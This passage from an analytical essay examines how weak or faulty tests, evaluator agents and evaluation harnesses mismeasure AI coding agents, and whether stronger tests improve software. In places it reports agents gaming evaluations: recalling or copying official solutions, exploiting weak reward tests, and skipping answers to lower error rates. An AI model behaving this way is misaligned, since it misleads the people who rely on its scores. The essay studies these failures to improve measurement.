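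Weak tests explain some of those passes, and memory may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the name from a later version of Django. An overly strict test can therefore reject a valid solution written from the issue alone and pass a model that has seen the official one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories on SWE-bench Pro, which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped for that reason.

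### Why METR and OpenAI can both be right

METR estimated how many passing patches a maintainer would turn down. OpenAI counted how many often-failed problems have faulty tests. To find the net effect, let *s* be the score, *a* the share of passes that are defective, and *b* the share of failures that are sound. Then

score − true share of sound work = *sa* − (1 − *s*)*b*

The first term is the share of undeserved passes, and the second is the share of undeserved failures. They cancel when *b*/*a* = *s*/(1 − *s*). For an agent that scores 80%, they cancel only if a failed patch is four times as likely to be sound as a passed patch is to be defective.

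In METR's study, undeserved passes come to about 24 percentage points after adjustment, and roughly 42% of patches failed the tests. For wrongful rejections to cancel out the undeserved passes, 57% of the failed patches would have had to be acceptable. METR found an acceptable failed patch for one of the 27 issues, and even the upper limit of 19% is far below 57%. SWE-bench Verified clearly overstated how often those five models produced patches a maintainer would merge.

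The answer is less clear for stronger agents judged only on whether their patches work. *SWE-ABS* lowered the average score of 30 leading agents by 14.6 points with its tests. Those agents had already failed about 26% of the tasks, so about 55% of their failed patches would have to be sound for wrong rejections to equal wrong passes. That share is conceivable, since OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, but a patch for one of those problems can still be wrong. Nobody has published the share of these agents' failed patches that were sound.

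The direction of the error can also change as agents improve. Once an agent can do most of the tasks, more and more of its failures will come from broken tests. Lee and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a judge overrates poor systems and underrates very good ones. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and many of the failures there were probably ordinary mistakes. OpenAI, by contrast, began with the problems that o3 had not solved.

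### When the evaluator misuses the software

Agents that test software by using it can also pass bad work or reject good work. Chen and colleagues found that agents expose many defects without recognising them. An agent may also report that working software is broken because it clicked in the wrong place, missed a control further down the page, or gave up too soon.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *DiagEval* why a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one. Completing a task shows that the software allows it, but failing rules out only the route the tester tried. In one example, an agent had to upvote a post in a particular section of a discussion site. It stayed on the home page, couldn't find the post and marked the site as failing. A plain retry failed in much the same way.

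DiagEval starts only when a test fails. A language model reads the record of the failed attempt, picks a step to restart from and chooses the most likely explanation, which can be a missed control, something hidden from view, faulty reasoning or an unstable program. It proposes five follow-up checks suited to that explanation and runs up to three. If the agent may have overlooked something, a check might scroll down or open a menu. If the program seems unstable, the check repeats the same action. In the example, the system judged that the agent had probably not seen enough of the site. It sent the agent to the right section, where the post's vote count rose from 1,500 to 1,501.

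The researchers tried this on two web-development benchmarks with known correct verdicts, using 502 test cases from WebDevJudge-Unit and 429 from RealDevBench. Without diagnosis, the evaluator's verdicts were right in 69.9% of the WebDevJudge-Unit cases and 65.0% of the RealDevBench cases. Up to two rounds of diagnosis raised those figures to 78.3% and 81.6%. Both error rates can also be calculated from the published counts.

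| Benchmark | Diagnosis | Sound cases failed | Defective cases passed | Reported pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebDevJudge-Unit | Before | 114 of 279 (41%) | 37 of 223 (17%) | 40% | 56% |
| WebDevJudge-Unit | After | 46 of 279 (16%) | 63 of 223 (28%) | 59% | 56% |
| RealDevBench | Before | 132 of 338 (39%) | 18 of 91 (20%) | 52% | 79% |
| RealDevBench | After | 50 of 338 (15%) | 29 of 91 (32%) | 74% | 79% |

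Before diagnosis, the evaluator scored the software 16 points too low on one benchmark and 27 points too low on the other, so false failures were the larger problem here. Diagnosis removed more than half of them but let through more defective software. This is partly because DiagEval accepts the software as soon as one check seems to succeed, so each extra check is another chance for a false pass, as with an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass. After diagnosis, the pass rate on WebDevJudge-Unit was slightly too high.

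Diagnosis was still a better use of money than a stronger tester. Testing with the inexpensive model Gemini 3 Flash Preview and two rounds of diagnosis cost $0.15 per case on WebDevJudge-Unit and $0.23 on RealDevBench. The same testing framework running Claude Opus 4.6 without diagnosis cost about $0.40 per case and reached only 74.1% and 69.9%. But DiagEval depends on a second language model to interpret each failure, and the researchers set several of its parameters by hand.

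#### Tools that misreport the screen

Even a careful agent can reach the wrong verdict if its tools give it false information. An agent operates an interface through separate tools that capture the screen, turn its decisions into clicks or keystrokes, and report what happened. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in this tool layer across 40 open-source applications. In 119 of them, the application did the wrong thing and no error stopped it.

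In one case, a desktop agent tried to send a WhatsApp message. It typed the greeting correctly and clicked where the send button appeared. But its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

A tester with this fault could report that a working send button is broken. Other tools reported success before the interface had changed, which could lead a tester to pass a button that does nothing. Shao and colleagues studied agents that operate interfaces for any purpose, not evaluators in particular. They also searched the other 39 applications for each confirmed fault and counted every match. The 335 cases therefore show that such faults are widespread, but not how often they change a test verdict.

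### Errors in the evaluation software

The program that runs an evaluation and adds up the results can also have bugs, even when it passes all its own tests. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a system for evaluating agents that check banks' credit models. One early version of the system passed all 15 of its own checks but had three defects, a later one passed all 41 but had five, and another passed all 62 but had one.

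Several of these nine defects almost guaranteed a good result. In one, the check that was supposed to compare a program with a reference never ran the program, so every comparison passed. In another, the program under test reused the reference code, so any mistake in the reference would appear in both. A third excluded missing or invalid answers from the error rate, so an agent could lower that rate by not answering.

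AI-assisted reviews led by the author found the defects. The author then built 16 deliberately faulty versions of the system to confirm that the current checks reject them. Three passed until the author added checks for those faults. The test cases are synthetic and no language model has yet taken the evaluation, so the example shows how such errors arise but not how common they are.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, found similar faults in a platform that people were using. An operator with no formal training in software had directed coding agents to build it for a healthcare practice. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 80 of 100 checks return a result and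 76 pass, such a report shows 95%, although only 76% of all the checks have passed.

The most damaging error was a false failure, in which a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a fault and disrupted the practice's operations by repeatedly trying to repair it. When a program acts on a verdict without asking anyone, a false failure can do more harm than denying an agent credit, so it is not necessarily the safer error. The operator came to distrust any test that had only ever passed, and had the agents deliberately recreate a fault to see whether the test would fail. The study covers one operator and one platform, and it cannot show whether these habits reduced defects.

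### The level of a score and the ranking it gives

A score can be far too high or too low and still put agents in the right order. If the tests make the same errors on every agent's work, with the same *f* and *r*, the pass-rate formula gives

difference in scores = (1 − *r* − *f*) × difference in true quality

If an evaluation has a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-failure rate of 10%, one agent's true lead of 10 points over another appears as a lead of 6. The ranking stays the same as long as the two rates add up to less than 100%. Someone who only wants to choose between two agents could therefore tolerate large errors that would badly mislead someone who wants to know how much work an agent can do unaided.

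The errors often differ between agents, though. Suppose 60% of agent A's patches are sound and the tests pass 20% of its defective ones. For agent B, the figures are 55% and 50%. If the tests reject no sound work, A scores 68% and B scores 77.5%. B might write more convincing mistakes, or it might have learned from similar tests which faults they tend to miss.

METR's study contains a possible case of this. In it, METR converted both kinds of verdict into time horizons, a measure it also estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol.

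| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second to joint last. Every model's time horizon differs greatly between the two measures, and METR considers this difference the only robust result here. The time horizons are partly extrapolated because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, so differences of a few minutes in the last column mean little. GPT-5's fall is still believable because the maintainers also complained more about the quality of its code.

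A model's score also depends on the tools and limits that evaluators give it. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page announced a major upgrade of its testing setup and reported that the models it had rerun scored significantly higher on the same benchmark. METR had used patches from before that upgrade, and it guesses that a better setup would affect the automated and maintainers' scores about equally.

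### What would settle the dispute

The most useful study would review random samples of both the passes and the failures of current agents on one benchmark. METR reviewed nearly all the passes but only a few failures that happened to be at hand, while OpenAI concentrated on problems that models often failed. Sampling both would let researchers calculate *a* and *b* for the same agents and see which error is larger.

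Reviewers should not know who wrote a patch or whether it passed the tests. METR hid who wrote each patch but told its maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, which could have made them more trusting or led them to look for subtler faults. It would also help to have two people review each patch independently, and to include human patches, as METR did, to measure how often reviewers reject good work. Reviewers should answer separately whether a patch does what the issue asks and whether they would merge it, because the tests may be fairly accurate on the first question but pass many patches that reviewers would not merge.

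Where possible, a reviewer who thinks a verdict is wrong should have to prove it by running code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 training tasks that follows this rule. An auditor who claims the tests are too strict has to produce an alternative fix that the tests reject, and one who claims they are too weak has to produce a counterexample that exposes a faulty patch. This prevents reviewers from reporting errors they can't demonstrate, but someone must still decide whether the alternative fix is reasonable, and in this audit language models made that decision.

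The criteria for deciding whether a failed program is genuinely wrong can change the result a great deal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed a stronger one. Under its first written criteria, 69% were genuinely wrong. Refining the criteria lowered the share to 60% and then to 48%. Some of the added tests had rejected correct code or used invalid inputs, and other programs had failed because of differing conventions or time or memory limits. An auditor should therefore write down the criteria before seeing the results and publish any later changes, as this paper did.

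The samples do not need to be very large. If an agent scored 75%, with a fifth of its passes defective and half its failures sound, reliable reviewers could estimate the net bias to within about 4.5 percentage points by checking a random sample of 200 passes and 200 failures. That would be precise enough to detect a bias as large as the one METR found. But the net bias in this example is only 2.5 points, because the two errors nearly cancel, so the sample could not show whether the score was too high or too low.

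## Do stronger tests improve the software or only lower the score?

When a stronger test suite lowers a score from 98% to 74%, as in the opening section's example, the programs themselves don't change. The claim that stronger tests make software more reliable could mean that a program that passes is more likely to be sound, or that a developer who discards the failures is left with a better set of programs. It could also mean that an agent writes better programs when it works or trains against stronger tests, which is the only one of these effects that changes what the agent builds.

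In the earlier retry example, 30% of attempts were sound, and the weak test also passed 20% of the defective ones. Suppose a stronger test passes only 5% of the defective attempts.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Tasks with a sound program accepted | Tasks with a defective program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 30% | 14% |
| Stronger | 1 | 30% | 3.5% |
| Weak | 10 | 68% | 32% |
| Stronger | 10 | 88% | 10% |

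With one attempt, the stronger test rejects most of the defective programs but doesn't increase the number of sound ones. With ten attempts, more tasks end with sound software, because the agent tries again when the weak test would have accepted a defective program. The agent is no better at programming, since each attempt still has a 30% chance of being sound.

Most of the evidence on stronger tests concerns how reliably a pass indicates correct code. The SWE-bench studies regraded patches that agents had already submitted, so they could not show whether better tests would have led the agents to write better patches. DeepMind's new tests for AlphaCode come closer to showing the benefit of filtering, because far fewer of the solutions they accepted were wrong.

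Filtering works only if some of the drafts are sound. If an agent never writes a working compiler, a perfect filter leaves the developer with nothing. A filter that is too strict also discards good work, as Guo and colleagues' review process did.

### Hardening the tests without changing the program

Developers can also use models to strengthen a test suite without changing the program. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) studies a loop in which two models do this. One model, the Tester, writes a suite for a Python module. A mutation-testing tool then plants small faults in the module and lists the ones the suite misses. The other model, the Critic, writes tests for those faults. The loop stops after four rounds, or sooner if two rounds in a row catch nothing new.

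Otterson published the plan for the main experiment before running it. For each of four modules, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial suites, and every version of the loop started from the same frozen suite. When Claude Sonnet 5 was also the Critic, the loop caught an average of 78% of the planted faults that the initial suite had missed (95% interval 59% to 94%). It caught 99% on one module and 50% on another. Two of the four modules came from Otterson's own projects, so it's hard to say how well the result would apply to other code.

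Freezing the initial suites corrected a flaw in an earlier experiment, where each version of the loop started from a newly written suite. On one module, suites written by the same model caught from 50 to 168 planted faults, so one version of the loop could have looked better than another simply because it started from a better suite.

The earlier experiment also produced a false result because the software running it cut off Claude's longer replies at 16,000 tokens and gave them no credit. This made a Critic from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, appear to catch far more faults than a Claude Critic (*p* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). A review of the finished analysis found the error. After Otterson fixed the software and repeated the affected runs where possible, the *p*-value rose to 0.0625.

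Otterson reports that automatic checks also caught a crash that would have recorded every planted fault as missed and a configuration error that stopped new tests from running. The loop was designed so that no model would judge another's work, but the surrounding program could still bias the results in favour of one model.

In the main experiment, the GPT Critic caught 66 more faults than the Claude Critic, but 39 of those came from a single run. In that run, Claude's first reply broke the formatting rules and its second hit the new, higher length limit. The gap matters to someone choosing between the two setups, but it is weak evidence about which model writes better tests.

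Even if all of this had gone perfectly, catching planted faults would be only a proxy for catching real ones. The tool plants faults by making small changes to existing code, so they don't resemble missing features. The Critic also sees the faults it has to catch, which turns the mutation score into a target. On HumanEval, tests chosen by mutation testing also missed some of GPT-4's wrong programs.

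A more important limit for the software itself is that the loop keeps a new test only if the original module passes it twice. This removes tests with wrong expectations, but it also removes any test that correctly exposes a bug already in the module. A hardened suite can therefore catch later mistakes, but the loop doesn't fix existing bugs.

### Showing the agent stronger tests

Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents build better software when they can see stronger tests. In the main *SpecBench* runs, the visible tests checked features one at a time. The researchers then tried two stronger sets of visible tests, one with added tests that combine features and one with added combined tests about as difficult as the held-out ones. The held-out tests stayed the same throughout.

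Letting agents see combined tests had mixed results. On the SQL database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help when an agent can already build something but hasn't been shown that it needs to. The database fits this explanation, because a visible test that combines clauses will expose the separate handlers described earlier, and the agent can then give them a shared record of the columns.

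A compiler's parts depend on each other more closely, so a change that satisfies one test can break several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled to meet the conflicting requirements of a larger set of tests. Where the gap barely changed, they suspect the combinations were too hard for the agents.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. A better way to check it would be to predict which tasks an agent can do and then see whether richer tests help on those tasks. If the explanation is right, a stronger model should also benefit from combined tests on the compiler task.

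The gap is also an awkward measure for this experiment because the richer tests change the visible score too. Suppose an agent scores 100% on the visible tests and 65% on the held-out ones, a gap of 35 points. If harder visible tests lower its visible score to 74%, the gap falls to 9 points even though the software is no better. Agents usually got close to 100% on visible tests, so the database probably did improve, but a smaller gap alone doesn't prove it.

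The compiler result is more worrying. If the visible score was already close to 100%, it had almost no room to rise, so a gap 25 points wider would mean that the held-out score fell sharply and the extra tests made the compiler worse. But some compilers scored far below 100% on the visible tests, so part of the wider gap could have come from a higher visible score.

The more closely the hardest visible tests resemble the held-out tests, the less a good held-out score shows about combinations that neither set covers. Agents may also neglect whatever the visible tests leave out, as some did with the Angular library. Finding out whether richer visible tests improve the whole program would require a final check that differs from them.

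### Repair guided by using the program

An agent can also get feedback from a tester that operates the finished program. In *PlayCoder*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this with 43 applications with graphical interfaces, including games, text editors and desktop widgets. The models wrote important functions for existing projects, such as the main loop of a game, rather than whole applications.

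Each model had three attempts at each task. On the Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did best without any repair:

| Model | At least one attempt ran | Passed unit tests | Worked when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Claude produced a version that worked when used on about half of the tasks for which it wrote code that ran, and GPT-5 did so on about two fifths. GPT-4o mini wrote a version of Flappy Bird that ran without errors, but the bird could fly straight through the obstacles, so the game never ended. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may do much better.

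The tester is a language-model agent that looks at screenshots, clicks and types. Three engineers with more than five years' experience checked a random 100 of its passes and 100 of its failures. Peng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 16%. Their figures for agreement between the tester and the engineers match 5 wrong passes and 16 wrong failures, so the two rates are the shares of its passes and failures that were wrong (*a* and *b* in the previous section), not the false-pass rate *f* and the false-failure rate *r*.

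The tester checks only programs that have passed the unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the unit tests on 13.0% of the tasks, and the tester accepted a program on 9.9%. At the error rates above, wrong passes and wrong failures would each come to about half a percentage point, so they would almost cancel out.

When the tester finds a fault, a repair agent gets a report with screenshots, changes the code and sends it back, up to six times. In one case, the tile game 2048 passed its unit tests but was unplayable because the numbers were white on a white background. The repair agent fixed this by changing the colour.

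Peng and colleagues also ran the repair agent without the tester to measure what the tester adds. The table shows the share of Python tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Worked when used: repair alone | Worked when used: repair with the tester | Passed unit tests: repair alone | Passed unit tests: repair with the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5.3% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 19.7% |
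| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6.9% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 9.3% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 22.0% |

With the tester's help, the share of tasks with a working program roughly doubled or more. But the same tester guided the repairs and scored the results, so a faulty program that went through several rounds of repair had several chances to pass by mistake. The engineers measured the tester's 5% error rate before it guided any repairs, and the rate may be higher for programs that the repair agent had already changed to pass the tester's checks.

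The unit-test results are a better check because the tester does not decide them. These scores rose by 3 to 7 points, although the change for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is within the margin of error. This is reasonable evidence that feedback from using a program can improve it, though by less than the tester's own scores suggest.

Using the tester also takes extra computing, which could account for some of the gain. In a few of the published results, slightly more programs worked when used than passed the unit tests, which should be impossible because a program must pass the unit tests before it reaches the tester.

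Rajasekaran's evaluator at Anthropic gave similar feedback, but the system that used it also differed in planning and budget from the single agent it was compared with. Comparing the same repair agent with and without the tester shows more clearly what the feedback adds.

### Training on stronger tests

Tests can also affect how a model learns to program. In reinforcement learning on code, the model writes several programs for each training task, the tests score them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that scored well. If a weak test accepts a wrong program, the model gets a reward every time it writes that program. This consistent error doesn't average out over a long training run, as random scoring errors tend to.

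*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a controlled experiment on this question. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same 250 short Python tasks, with the same random seeds and amount of computing. One copy received rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a separate set of about 105 per task.

After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Under the paper's plan, published in advance, a difference of up to 1.5 points would count as unimportant. The result was within that limit for this model and for two others of similar size. The final evaluation used the same kind of tests as the stronger rewards, so any effect of that choice should have favored the copy trained on them.

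The weak tests raised the score by about 8 points during training without a matching gain in ability. But the model had already been writing the same kinds of wrong program before training, and their share of the rewards did not grow. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model new ways to exploit the tests.

This is good evidence that stronger tests don't always produce a better model, but weak evidence about the large models developers use as coding agents, because the paper's models were small and the functions short. The same paper cites arithmetic experiments in which researchers deliberately added systematic scoring errors, and training stalled or collapsed.

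#### Training agents on whole projects

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with agents that fix issues in large projects. The researchers examined 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual check, which only confirms that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the official fix. On 5,351 tasks, a plausible but wrong patch could still earn the full reward. On another 1,233, the tests required something the issue did not mention, so the researchers rewrote the issue.

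Researchers strengthened weak tests and compared training runs that differed only in their training data. Agents trained with the stronger tests appeared to master fewer of the training tasks but did better on new ones.

Other results from the same paper suggest that better data added much less than a better training procedure. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified with the original tasks and tests from one collection, and reached 65.0% with a filtered and repaired selection from three collections. It scored 38.3% on one version of SWE-bench Pro in both cases. These runs differed in more than their tests, so they give only a rough indication of how much better tests help.

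The final scores also came from SWE-bench, whose tests accept many wrong patches. A model can improve at passing them without improving as much at writing correct software. The comparison would be stronger if someone had checked the final patches with a stricter suite or by hand.

A lenient check can harm training even when the tests are sound. Agents have to write their commands in a fixed format, but training software often repairs badly formatted commands and runs them. In one run by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the agent's success rate on a small set of training tasks rose to about 75% and later collapsed as its formatting broke down. When they also checked the original text of each command before giving a reward, the run did not collapse. The stricter check changed what the model learned, but it applied to commands, not to finished software.

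#### Training on contest problems

Contest problems are easier to use for this kind of training because their answers are easy to check. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaced the tests in the collection DeepMind built for AlphaCode, and checked the new tests against 1.72 million solutions already labelled right or wrong. A 32-billion-parameter model did clearly better during training with the new tests than with the old ones. A comparison on new problems with independent tests would be more convincing, because each set of tests also affects the scores reported during training.

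*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) covers 26,600 problems with tests that accept fewer wrong programs and reject fewer correct ones. It reports that using such tests in reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's programming, and that they also help with rejection sampling, in which developers generate many programs and use only those that pass. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) continues this work with about 200 tests per problem and compares them with both earlier sets as a source of rewards.

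The results may differ because the models differ in ability. A small model may improve for a long time by fixing mistakes that even three tests can catch. Once a model rarely makes those mistakes, training with weak tests may improve it little further. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks, training methods and lengths of training. Repeating the controlled experiment with the same tasks and several sizes of model would test this explanation.

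### Evidence from software in use

Some developers have built stronger checks into everyday work. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which agents repeatedly try out a product, fix what fails and check that nothing else has broken. Roy added a user-acceptance gate after one agent built a service for testing trading strategies and wrote 38 unit tests for it. All the tests passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a request. It accepted jobs and then failed every one because the agent had never connected the parts needed to run them.

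At the gate, the agent that wrote a feature must also write instructions for testing it as a user would. Each step needs an exact command and an exact expected result, and at least one step must check that the program rejects bad input. A second agent follows the instructions in a clean copy of the project, without seeing the code changes or the original request.

Roy uses a weak model for the second agent, because a strong one might work out how to use the feature even if the instructions are incomplete. The second agent is not allowed to edit the product, and the system checks afterwards whether it did. If the feature fails, the task stays open and the first agent has to fix it.

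The gate would probably have caught the broken service. But the agent that built the feature still chooses what the instructions test, so a requirement it forgot may be missing from them too, and a second agent that follows them perfectly won't notice the omission.

Roy reports more than 1,094 merged changes to two products and no regressions, meaning that no change broke something that had worked before. The count includes only regressions that the system's own checks detected. No comparison group worked without the gate, so we can't tell how many defects it prevented.

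The system's tests of its own checks have a similar weakness. Roy planted bad inputs to see whether the quality checks would catch them. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of one type. After Roy's system gained fixed rules for the missed patterns, the checks caught all the planted inputs of that type. The checks improved on the planted inputs, but new kinds of bad input could still get through.

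Google has used mutation testing for years on a much larger scale. In a 2021 study, Petrović and colleagues analysed almost 15 million planted faults from Google's system and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests. They also examined serious bugs that Google had already fixed and found evidence that mutation testing could have warned developers when they introduced the bugs.

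This makes planted faults a more credible proxy. But even if a warning had appeared, a developer might not have prevented the bug, and the study predates today's coding agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed agents' changes after projects merged them, but it compared them with changes by people. It did not compare changes built with weak tests to changes built with strong ones.

### A trial that would settle the question

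A trial could give the same tasks to the same agent under three different conditions.

| Group | Tests the agent can see | Tests that decide whether to release the program |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests throughout | Weak | Weak |
| Strong filter only | Weak | Strong |
| Strong tests throughout | Strong | Strong |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of filtering, and comparing the last two would show whether strong feedback makes the agent build better software. When a program in any group fails the release tests, the agent should start again without learning which test it failed, because that would turn the release tests into feedback. The release tests should also differ from the visible ones, so that an agent can't pass by building to tests it has seen.

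The researchers would randomly assign the attempts at each task to the three groups. Every group would have the same computing budget, which would also cover running tests and starting again. The researchers should separately record the cost of writing the tests, because a developer would have to pay for that as well.

People who don't know which group a program came from would then use it for several months. A program that works well may attract more use and therefore more bug reports, so the researchers could give everyone the same jobs to do, or count serious defects per hour of use instead of total reports. Independent reviewers who also don't know the groups would decide which reports described real defects.

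The trial must also count tasks that never produce a program good enough to release. Otherwise, strong tests might seem to improve the software only because the hardest tasks drop out of the comparison. The main result should therefore be the share of all tasks that end with a program people can use without a serious defect.

If that share were 70% with weak tests and 80% with strong ones, the researchers would need about 290 programs in each group, or 870 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the average cost of a *SpecBench* run, about $19, one attempt at each program would cost around $17,000. Paying people to use the programs for months would probably cost far more.

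The same trial could test how the strength of the tests used in training affects the software. Researchers would train two copies of a current coding model on the same tasks with the same computing budget, rewarding one copy for passing weak tests and the other for passing strong ones. Both copies would then build the same new programs under the same release rules, and people would use the programs without knowing which copy had written them.
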